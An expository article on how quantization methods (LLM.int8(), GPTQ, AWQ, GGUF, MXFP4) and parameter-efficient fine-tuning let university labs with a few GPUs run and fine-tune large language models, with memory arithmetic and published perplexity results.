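# Quantization and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in University Research on Large Language Models

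## Why large language models did not fit on university GPUs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It learns through training, which adjusts numbers called parameters, or weights. A "65B" model has 65 billion of them. Researchers run such models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. A GPU works at full speed only on numbers stored in that memory, and the cards common in universities in 2024 had 24 to 80 GB of it.

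Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published several methods that reduced the memory large models need. Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of values. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a model further by adjusting a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Together, these methods let a researcher with one to eight GPUs work with models of 10 to 65 billion parameters and run safety experiments that had needed far more hardware.

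### Running a model

Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. At 16 bits, the usual precision for models of this period, a parameter takes two bytes, so a billion parameters take 2 GB and the weights of a 65B model take 130 GB. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, takes 352 GB (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, *PETALS*, 2022).

Besides the weights, GPU memory holds a store called the KV cache. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. In the attention step, the model compares the current token with the keys of all the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values. Old keys and values do not change, so the software keeps them in the cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache's size per token is 2 (a key and a value) × the number of layers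 × the width of the model × the bytes per number.

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, calculated the size of the key-value cache for a 13B model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Each token takes about 800 KB, so a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest that model could produce, takes 1.6 GB. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, typical of a 70B model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 2.5 MB per token and about 5 GB for the same length. A 13B model reading 32,000 tokens needs more than 25 GB of cache, by the arithmetic in *vToken* (2026), about as much memory as its weights take.

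Activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, take up much less memory here because the software can discard one layer's activations once the next layer has used them. On a 40 GB GPU running a 13B model, Kwon and colleagues found that weights took up about 65% of the memory and the cache close to 30%, with activations in the small remainder. They also found that the serving systems of the time used only 20% to 38% of the reserved cache space for real tokens, because they reserved room for the longest possible answer in advance.

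For short texts, whether a model fits on a GPU depends mainly on the size of its weights. The 16-bit weights of a 13B model take up 26 GB, slightly more than a 24 GB card can hold, even without the key-value cache.

### What training adds

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, for instance to make it follow instructions or to see whether it will unlearn its refusals. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. At each step, the software runs text through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to compute a gradient. The gradient adds a second number for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error.

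Adam, the most common training algorithm, also stores two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (the momentum) and one of the squares of those gradients (the variance). It uses both to set the size of the parameter's next step. Together, these averages are called the optimizer state. Each usually takes 32 bits, or four bytes, so the optimizer state is twice as large as the 16-bit weights and gradients combined.

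When the working weights have only 16 bits, rounding can erase a small update, so training usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight and applies the updates there. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy, 4 for the momentum and 4 for the variance. In its example, the weights of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fill 3 GB, but training the model takes at least 24 GB before any activations. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same 16 bytes.

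Without the master copy, the requirement falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 12. Two published figures are not directly comparable because they use different counts. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, put ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the 65B LLaMA model at more than 780 GB, which is 65 billion times 12 bytes. Borzunov and colleagues put fine-tuning of BLOOM at almost 3 TB, which is 176 billion times 16 bytes. The table applies both counts to four model sizes and gives the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs that would hold the result.

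| Model size | Weights at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning, 12 bytes per parameter | Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 80 GB GPUs for the weights | 80 GB GPUs for fine-tuning (12 bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B | 26 GB | 156 GB | 208 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 33B | 66 GB | 396 GB | 528 GB | 1 | 5 |
| 65B | 130 GB | 780 GB | 1,040 GB | 2 | 10 |
| 176B | 352 GB | 2,112 GB | 2,816 GB | 5 | 27 |

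These figures are lower bounds. Training software also has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them, and the activations grow with the length and number of texts in each step. For GPT-2, with 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted about 60 GB of activations, far more than the model itself. Checkpointing, a standard technique that keeps only some activations and recomputes the rest when needed, cut this to about 8 GB but required 33% more computation. Researchers can also shorten the texts or process fewer at a time. None of these measures reduces the 12 or 16 bytes per parameter, which don't depend on the amount of text. When training very large models, the same team sometimes ran out of memory with over 30% still free, because the free memory was split into pieces too small for the next request.

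### What universities had

The best-known description of academic hardware comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. For their own projects, respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most popular cards were the RTX 3090, a desktop card with 24 GB (about $1,300), the A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB ($4,800), and the A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB ($19,000). Only 10% had access to the newer H100.

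Few could rent hardware instead, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A machine with eight 80 GB A100s cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. In 41% of cases, the institution's cluster did not support running one job across several machines. One respondent called the missing connection between machines "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models".

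The arithmetic supports that remark. Four 24 GB cards have 96 GB of memory, enough to fully fine-tune a model of about 8 billion parameters at 12 bytes per parameter, or 6 billion at 16. Four 80 GB A100s raise those limits to about 27 billion and 20 billion. Even eight A100s, with 640 GB, don't have enough memory to fully fine-tune the 65B model at 12 bytes per parameter.

Two workarounds existed before the methods of 2021 to 2023, and both had limits. Rajbhandari and colleagues had shown in 2019 how to divide the weights, gradients and optimizer states among GPUs instead of putting a full copy on each. This lets a group combine the memory of all its GPUs, but it doesn't reduce the total required, so the group still needs ten A100s. The other workaround, offloading, keeps the weights in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk and loads them onto the GPU layer by layer. Borzunov and colleagues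 calculated that BLOOM would then need at least 5.5 seconds per token from ordinary memory and 22 seconds from disk, so a 200-token answer would take at least 18 minutes. Offloading is more efficient when a job processes many tokens in parallel, which made it practical for some experiments but not for interactive use.

The 2024 data come from fifty volunteers recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so they are weak evidence about all universities today. Newer and larger datasets mostly agree on the number of GPUs, although they mix academic and industry authors. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, the median for accepted papers was four, and the A100 was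 the most common type. Published numbers may be too low, because where the team could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from papers at the three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more. A100-class cards had dominated since 2023. GPUs got much faster over these years, but a faster GPU can't necessarily fit a larger model. Kwon and colleagues pointed out that the H100 more than doubled the A100's computing speed while the maximum memory stayed at 80 GB.

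None of this replaces a survey of only academics. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 figures of four GPUs and no cloud budget to describe academic access in November 2026.

Memory was not necessarily what held most researchers back. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, they named talent more often than computing power as a limit on which projects they pursued. Lack of data was also a more common reason to reject a project than lack of computing power. These answers cover all of AI, and much of AI never needed a 65B model. They may also reflect adaptation, since someone who has planned around four GPUs for years will propose projects that run on four GPUs. In the 2024 survey, which asked specifically about GPUs, 66% rated their satisfaction with their clusters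 at 3 out of 5 or lower. The two surveys' results are compatible, and the case for memory-saving methods requires only that certain experiments on large models were impossible without more memory.

### Models to download

The shortage began to matter in 2022 because much larger models became available. Until then, the largest dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) that anyone could download had about 20 billion parameters. In May 2022 Meta released its OPT family, letting anyone download the models up to 66B and offering the 175B version to researchers on request. BigScience, an open research collaboration, released BLOOM the same year. Meta's LLaMA followed in early 2023, in sizes from 7B to 65B, and Hao and colleagues found that it was the most used model family in the papers they studied. Licences could be restrictive, but the non-commercial terms that the catalogue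 *Transformer models* (2023) lists for OPT were little obstacle to a university.

Training a comparable model from scratch instead was impractical. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training even a 6.9B-parameter model would take 32 days on eight H100s with the best settings they could find.

Researchers could also pay to send text to a model on a company's computers and read the replies. This is enough for many questions, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or whether it contradicts itself. But Meta's researchers argued in *OPT* (2022) that such restricted access had limited the study of how and why the models work, and Borzunov and colleagues pointed out that users of these services could neither change how the model computes nor see its internal states. Researchers need a model's activations to test whether it internally represents a statement as false even while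 asserting it. Gradients make it far easier to search systematically for an input that breaks the model's safety training. To find out how a few hundred bad examples change a model's behaviour, researchers need some way to alter its weights. The price of each query could also make a large study unaffordable.

### Two ways to need less memory

One way to save memory is to store each weight in fewer bits. The 65B model shrinks from 130 GB to 65 GB at 8 bits and to about 33 GB at 4 bits. The lower precision introduces rounding error in every weight, and the difficulty is to round without damaging the model.

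The other way to save memory is to train fewer parameters. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes instead of 12 or 16 because it needs no stored gradient, master copy or optimizer state. According to Dettmers and colleagues, the trained parameters commonly amount to 0.2% of the model's size. For the 65B model, that is 130 million parameters, which take about 2 GB at the full 16 bytes each.

Neither parameter-efficient fine-tuning nor quantization alone is enough to fine-tune a 65B model on a small machine. Even with its weights frozen, the model takes up 130 GB at 16 bits. Dettmers and colleagues observed that the quantization methods available before 2023 worked for running models but failed during training. They combined the two approaches and fine-tuned the model on one 48 GB GPU.

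## Running a model with weights stored in 8 or 4 bits

A quantized number can take one of 256 values at 8 bits and one of 16 at 4 bits. How much quantization degrades a model depends largely on how the method spaces these values. The simplest spacing fails on large models, which need compression most.

### Absmax quantization

Absmax quantization, short for absolute maximum, spaces the values evenly and lets the largest number in a group set the spacing. At 8 bits the formula is

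q = round(127 × x / m)

where x is the original number, m is the largest absolute value in the group, and q is the whole number that the software stores, between −127 and 127. To recover an approximation of x, the software computes q × m / 127, so it also has to keep m, once per group.

In the group (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 60), the largest absolute value is 60, so one step is 60/127, or about 0.47. Measured in steps, the four numbers are 1.06, −2.54, 0.64 and 127, which round to 1, −3, 1 and 127. The software recovers them as 0.47, −1.42, 0.47 and 60, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.3 is lost. Without the 60, a step is about 0.009. The other three numbers become 53, −127 and 32, and the software recovers them as 0.501, −1.2 and 0.302.

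A variant called zeropoint quantization spreads the available codes between the smallest and largest numbers in the group. In the example, absmax leaves almost all the negative codes unused. Zeropoint uses them, which reduces the step to about 0.24, just small enough to give 0.5 and 0.3 different codes. However, it needs an extra correction in every multiplication, which makes it slower on GPUs.

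### Outlier features and LLM.int8()

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. The activation matrix has a row for each token and a column for each feature, one dimension of the model's internal state. The weight matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each output. To do this in fast 8-bit arithmetic, the GPU needs both matrices in 8 bits, and Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, showed that in large models the activations look a lot like the example with the 60. Their method handles each multiplication in five steps:

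1. Find every feature (column of activations) that contains a value with a magnitude above 6.
2. Take out those columns and the matching rows of weights, and multiply them in 16 bits.
3. In the remainder, which holds more than 99.9% of the values, give each row of activations and each column of weights its own absmax scale and round everything to 8 bits.
4. Multiply the whole numbers and divide each result by the two scales that went into it.
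5. Add the 16-bit and 8-bit results together.

The separate scales in step 3 stop a large value in one row from reducing the precision of the other rows. They can't handle the outliers alone, because the outliers sit in the same few columns for most tokens, so most rows contain at least one. The method therefore also needs to process those columns in 16-bit precision.

The team tested the method with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. The table gives the perplexity of five models on web text.

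| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision (32 bits) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit absmax, scales per row and column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| 8-bit zeropoint, one scale per matrix | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

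With plain absmax quantization, the 13B model predicts text worse than the 1.3B model. LLM.int8() restores the 13B model's perplexity to exactly its full-precision value. The perplexity tests stopped at 13B, so the evidence for sizes up to 175B is accuracy on four standard benchmarks. Meta's OPT models scored the same on these with LLM.int8() as at 16 bits, while the largest ones fell to chance with ordinary 8-bit rounding.

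The same paper contains the best-known description of the outliers. In small models, features with unusually large values appear in some layers and for some texts. As models grow, the outliers spread to more layers. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumps from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. A 6.7B model processing 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values, all in six feature dimensions. In the 13B model, the most common outlier has a median value of −58, while ordinary features mostly stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

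The jump may be less abrupt than it sounds, because the 6B and 6.7B models came from different developers and were trained with different software. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the spread of outliers against perplexity instead of parameter count, the spread rose smoothly. They concluded that it depends more on how well a model predicts text than on the model's size.

The model depends heavily on these few dimensions. When the team set them to zero, the highest probability in the attention step fell on average from about 40% to about 20%, and perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Setting seven randomly chosen dimensions to zero raised perplexity by only about 0.1%. Rounding the outliers badly, or letting them ruin the rounding of everything else, therefore does far more harm than one would expect from so few dimensions.

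LLM.int8() slows small models down, because searching for outliers and converting numbers back and forth takes more time than the 8-bit arithmetic saves. In a benchmark of one large multiplication, it ran at about a seventh of the 16-bit speed for the smallest GPT-3-style model and 0.86 times that speed for a 6.7B one. It was faster only from 13B upwards, reaching 1.81 times the 16-bit speed at 175B. For whole models, the gain mostly disappeared. BLOOM took 239 milliseconds per token at 16 bits on eight 80 GB A100s, and 247 milliseconds with LLM.int8() on only three.

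### What 8 bits made possible on university machines

Dettmers and colleagues listed the largest model that each of several machines could run with 16-bit weights and with 8-bit weights. On a desktop with four 24 GB RTX 3090s, the largest model rose from OPT-30B to OPT-66B. On a server with eight 3090s or eight 40 GB A100s, it rose from OPT-66B to OPT-175B or BLOOM. Eight 80 GB A100s could already run the largest models at 16 bits. On Google's Colab service, it rose from a 6B model to OPT-13B on the paid version's 15 GB GPU, and from a 1.3B model to an 11B model on the free version's 12 GB GPU.

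OPT-175B barely fits on the eight-card server. Its weights take up about 175 GB of the cards' combined 192 GB, leaving about 17 GB for the key-value cache and everything else. That is enough to process a few short texts at a time. Still, before this, a group with such a server had to either rent hardware or use the slow offloading methods. The team released the code as an open-source library, bitsandbytes, and built it into Hugging Face Transformers, which many researchers already used to load models. Researchers could use it without any preparation or extra data.

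### Rounding to 4 bits

Four bits allow only 16 values, which made rounding the activations much harder still, so the 4-bit methods of 2022 and 2023 compress only the weights. The GPU stores the weights in 4 bits, converts them back to 16-bit numbers as each layer needs them, and multiplies them by 16-bit activations. This saves no arithmetic, but it can speed up text generation, because a GPU generating one token at a time for one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) note in *The case for 4-bit precision* that loading a number usually takes more than 100 times as long as computing with it.

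Most 4-bit formats divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that a large weight reduces precision only within its block. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model usually takes somewhat more than 4 bits per weight.

#### GPTQ

Rounding every weight to its nearest value makes the error in each weight as small as possible, but that isn't the error that matters. What matters is how far the layer's output moves. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, looked for the rounded weight matrix Ŵ that minimises

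‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original matrix and X holds the inputs that the layer receives for some sample text. They used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a web corpus.

GPTQ rounds the weights in a fixed order, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to compensate for the error. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.4, the two inputs are almost always equal, and weights must be whole numbers. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number turns both into 0, so the output drops from 0.8 times the input to 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The output is then off by 0.2 times the input instead of 0.8.

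To know which weights can stand in for which, the method needs second-order information: how the squared error curves as the weights change. For this error, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is H = 2XXᵀ, so it depends only on the inputs and records which of them tend to move together. When the method rounds weight w_q, it adds

δ = −(w_q − round(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (H⁻¹)_:,q

to the remaining weights in the same row. Here [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th entry on the diagonal of the inverse, and (H⁻¹)_:,q is its q-th column.

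The formula comes from an earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, which chose the least harmful weight to round next, separately for each row. That took too long for billions of parameters. Frantar and colleagues found that on large layers almost any order works about as well. Using one order for all rows let them update H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight. They also grouped the updates into batches of 128 columns, which suits a GPU's memory. Accumulated numerical errors had spoiled some layers in models above a few billion parameters, so they used a more stable procedure to compute the parts of H⁻¹ they needed in advance.

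The process took 4.2 hours for OPT-175B and 3.8 hours for BLOOM on a single 80 GB A100. The GPU never holds the full model, since the software loads and rounds one block of layers at a time. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with one scale for each whole row of weights.

| Model | 16 bits | Nearest rounding, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | Nearest rounding, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
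| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | about 3,400 | 11.61 |
| OPT-66B | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 | about 6,100 | 14.16 |
| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | about 7,300 | 8.68 |
| BLOOM-176B | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 | 571 | 8.64 |

When its weights are rounded to the nearest 4-bit value, OPT-175B performs worse than the uncompressed OPT-13B. With 4-bit GPTQ, its perplexity rises by 0.03. Larger models generally degraded less. OPT-66B was the exception, which the GPTQ team linked to a large number of units in its early layers that never activate.

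OPT-175B takes about 63 GB at 3 bits, and its cache for 2,048 tokens takes another 9 GB, so the model fits on one 80 GB A100. It doesn't fit at 4 bits. The model needs five of these GPUs at 16 bits and three with LLM.int8(). The 3-bit version produced a token every 130 milliseconds on two 48 GB A6000s, compared with 589 milliseconds for the 16-bit version on eight A6000s.

Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so it may rise only slightly even if quantization makes a model refuse fewer requests or damages the internal features that researchers study. Frantar and colleagues called for a thorough study of such side effects, especially bias.

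#### AWQ

GPTQ adjusts the weights to fit the sample text, which can hurt performance if that text is unlike the text the model later processes. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AWQ* by quantizing OPT-6.7B to 3 bits with either medical abstracts or company emails as the sample, then evaluating it on both. A mismatch between the sample and test text raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with their own method.

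AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) starts from an experiment on OPT-6.7B. The model has a perplexity of 10.86 at 16 bits, and rounding its weights to the nearest 3-bit value raises this to 23.54. Lin and colleagues then kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that multiply one input feature. Choosing the channels at random didn't help, and choosing those with the largest weights barely lowered perplexity, to 22.37. Choosing those with the largest input activations lowered it to 11.39. An error in a weight does more harm when the weight multiplies a large activation, which connects this result to the outliers that LLM.int8() isolates.

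Storing 1% of the channels in a different format is awkward for a GPU, so AWQ instead protects these channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s before rounding and dividing the matching activations by s. The two changes would cancel out if the weights weren't rounded. The typical rounding error stays about as large as before, because the step size depends on the largest weight in the block, which rarely changes. Dividing the activations by s therefore reduces the error's effect. A factor of 2 for the top 1% of channels cut perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. A factor of 4 did slightly worse (12.36), because the enlarged weights more often became the largest in their block and made the steps coarser for the other weights. AWQ therefore searches for the best compromise in each layer, using only the average size of the activations, and reaches 11.39 without any 16-bit channels.

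At 4 bits, quantizing weights in small blocks keeps perplexity close to its 16-bit value, even with nearest rounding. With blocks of 128 weights, the 65B LLaMA model has a perplexity of 3.67 after nearest rounding, 3.66 after GPTQ and 3.62 after AWQ, compared with 3.53 at 16 bits. On the 7B LLaMA, standard GPTQ did worse than nearest rounding (6.22 against 5.96), although a version that processes the weights in a different order fixed this. The choice of method matters much more at 3 bits, where the 65B model's perplexity is 4.24 after nearest rounding and 3.95 after AWQ.

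GPTQ and its variants remain the usual choice. *G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls them "the de facto standard" and tries to fix two weaknesses. The original method corrects each layer without regard to the rest of the model, and later versions that consider the whole model rely on estimates made before any rounding. G2PTQ refreshes the estimates before each block of layers and quantizes an 8B model in 2.24 hours with 12.54 GB of memory, well within the capacity of a desktop graphics card.

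#### GGUF

GGUF is a file format rather than a rounding method. It is the format used by llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers and can split the work between the processor and a GPU. One GGUF file holds the weights and everything else needed to run the model, such as its vocabulary. The weights can be stored in several quantization types, such as Q4_K, and different parts of a model can use different types.

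Q4_K groups weights into blocks of 32, each with a scale and an offset. To save space, it stores each scale and offset in 6 bits, and every eight blocks share a pair of 16-bit numbers used to convert them back. The total is 4.5 bits per weight.

A volunteer often converts a popular model into many sizes, and users pick the largest one that fits. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, by ubergarm, offers versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, at sizes including 543.6 GiB (4.55 bits per weight), 485.0 GiB (4.06 bits), 459.4 GiB (3.85 bits) and 388.3 GiB. The conversion used an importance matrix, or "imatrix", which records the size of the activations that are multiplied by each group of weights. The matrix guides the rounding on much the same principle as AWQ.

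### A large model at 4 bits or a small one at 16

A group with 26 GB for weights can load a 13B model at 16 bits, a 26B model at 8 bits or a 52B model at 4 bits. The larger models have more parameters but store each one less precisely, so it isn't obvious which model performs best. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments to find out. They tested models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, from families including OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-2, at 3 to 16 bits, and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks of text completion and common sense.

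For the same total number of bits, accuracy rose with each reduction in precision from 16 bits to 4, then fell at 3. So a 4-bit model generally beat a 16-bit model with a quarter as many parameters. The one exception was BLOOM-176B, which did slightly but not significantly better at 3 bits than at 4. The largest OPT and Pythia models scored close to chance at 3 bits.

Few refinements improved on this. Reducing the block size from 1,024 weights to 64 added only 0.24 bits per weight but helped the Pythia models almost as much as a fifth bit would have. Spacing the values unevenly also helped, especially when each value represented an equal share of the weights. QLoRA's NF4 data type develops this idea. Keeping the weights for the top 2% of outlier dimensions at 16 bits stabilised the 3-bit models but made no difference at 4 bits. Outliers are thus mainly a problem when rounding activations,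 and weights can be stored in 4 bits without special treatment.

The 4-bit rule applies to groups that can choose any model size. A 48 GB GPU can't hold a 175B model even at 4 bits but can hold a 66B model at 5, so Dettmers and Zettlemoyer recommend 5 bits in that case. They mainly tested simple rounding methods that don't use sample text. In a small comparison, 2-bit GPTQ had lower perplexity than their 3-bit method (9.18 against 9.99) when both used blocks of 64 weights, so better rounding might move the optimum below 4 bits.

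### Heavily trained models

The models in that study were trained on little text by later standards. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter for the 12B version. Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024). That paper examines whether training on so many tokens per parameter makes a model harder to compress.

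They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens each and quantized the results with GPTQ. The increase in loss (the prediction error that training reduces, equal to the logarithm of perplexity) followed the formula

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits after quantization, and C, a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the bits decrease. At some point, further training adds more rounding damage than it removes prediction error, and the quantized model gets worse the longer the original trains. One possible explanation is that a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight, so that the same rounding destroys more.

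*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with larger models. The study covers more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (copies saved at various points in training) of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In its fitted formula, doubling the training text multiplies the increase in loss from quantization by about 1.4, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by nearly 5. The formula predicts that 4-bit rounding raises the loss by 0.2 for a 7B model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, a 70B model trained on 17 trillion, or a 405B model trained on 48 trillion. An increase of 0.2 cuts the average probability of the correct token to about 80% of its former value.

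These predictions extrapolate far beyond the data, which ended at 206 billion tokens, and they look too pessimistic for at least one model. For a 7B model trained on 13 trillion tokens, the formula gives a rise of 0.4 in the loss, enough to increase perplexity by about half. Llama-3.1-8B belongs to the same heavily trained family as Llama-3-8B. In tests reported in *OSFP4* (2026), its instruction-tuned version averaged 79.2% on four benchmarks at 16 bits and 76.1% in NVIDIA's version, which stores both weights and activations in 4 bits. Accuracy and perplexity are different measures, but such a large increase in perplexity would probably have lowered accuracy by more than three points. The drop was larger than average on grade-school mathematics problems, where the score fell from 86.0% to 80.9%.

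Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the damage to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights and which developers lower towards the end of training. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32B parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3B model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed almost flat for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the learning rate came down.

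Earlier comparisons of models trained for different lengths of time couldn't separate the effect of more training text from that of a falling learning rate, because the usual schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues instead trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and lowered the rate at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Quantization did about the same damage each time. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' analysis with this schedule, the damage grew more slowly with the amount of text for a 70-million-parameter model and didn't grow at all for the 160-million-parameter one. They also found that averaging the weights of several related checkpoints made a model easier to quantize.

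These results are stronger evidence about large, heavily trained models because they include some, while the controlled experiments used small ones. They undercut the forecast that 4-bit rounding must stop working as training sets grow. They don't fully restore the 2022 rule, because none of these studies repeated the comparison at equal memory with recent models. Both sets of results suggest that two models of the same size may lose very different amounts of performance at 4 bits, so the figures for OPT or BLOOM are a poor guide to a model from 2025.

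### Models published in 4 bits

Rounding does less damage if the model has adapted to it during training. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights whenever the model makes a prediction but uses precise copies of the weights and precise gradients for the updates, so training finds weights that still work after rounding. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) distinguishes this from training in low precision throughout, which also rounds the gradients to reduce the computation needed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in this second way, using 8 bits.

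OpenAI used quantization-aware training for its first large open-weight models in years. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few for each token. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. This makes it fast for its size, but the GPU still has to hold all the experts, so memory is the main obstacle. OpenAI rounded the expert weights, which make up over 90% of the total, to about 4 bits during the later stages of training. The larger model takes 60.8 GiB and fits on one 80 GB GPU, whereas 16-bit weights would take about 234 GB. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs in 16 GB.

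MXFP4 stores each weight as one of the values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, times a power of two that 32 neighbouring weights share. If that power is 1/64, for example, the smallest positive weight is 1/128 and the largest is 6/64. Each value takes 4 bits and the shared power takes 8, for a total of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's competing format, NVFP4, uses the same list of values but shares a scale among only 16 weights and doesn't restrict it to powers of two. It takes 4.5 bits per weight and, according to *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), is usually more accurate.

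Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2 Thinking, used plain 4-bit integers. It explained on its Kimi website that quantization often substantially damages models that reason at length before answering, so it applied quantization-aware training to the expert weights. It reports that the model generates text about twice as fast, and gives all its benchmark results at 4 bits.

Some developers release models that are already quantized. A researcher who downloads gpt-oss in MXFP4, for example, has the model that OpenAI released, not someone else's approximation of it. If a group compresses the model further or converts it to a different format, the new copy may differ from the original.

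Some developers and hardware companies still compress after training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an NVFP4 version made from finished 16-bit weights, which stores only the experts in 4 bits and leaves the attention layers at 16. Its developers chose the scales that kept its predictions closest to those of the 16-bit version on 64 long transcripts of agent tasks. Their best recipe reduced the average divergence by about 8% compared with nearest rounding, but also compressing some of the other layers removed most of that gain. NVIDIA (2026) published an NVFP4 version of Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, in August 2026, and VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

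In at least one test, training in 4 bits from the beginning has nearly matched training in 16 bits. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports a run with the gpt-oss-20b design that ended at a loss of 3.3350, against 3.3283 for the 16-bit run. It needed 5% more steps than the 16-bit run to reach a set target, while a simpler 4-bit recipe needed 20% more. The improvement came from keeping weights from flipping back and forth between two neighbouring values. These results contrast with a prediction from Kumar and colleagues, whose formulas treat a model trained in fewer bits as if it had fewer parameters. They estimated that 7 to 8 bits is the most efficient precision for training and expected that going below 4 would require models more than four times as large.

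Software support has become less of a barrier. *QUASAR* (2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models on GPUs, accepts 4-bit integer weights and both newer formats. However, NVFP4 arithmetic runs natively only on NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs. The A100s and RTX 3090s that many universities own have no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so on these GPUs the newer formats save memory, but calculations still run at higher precision.

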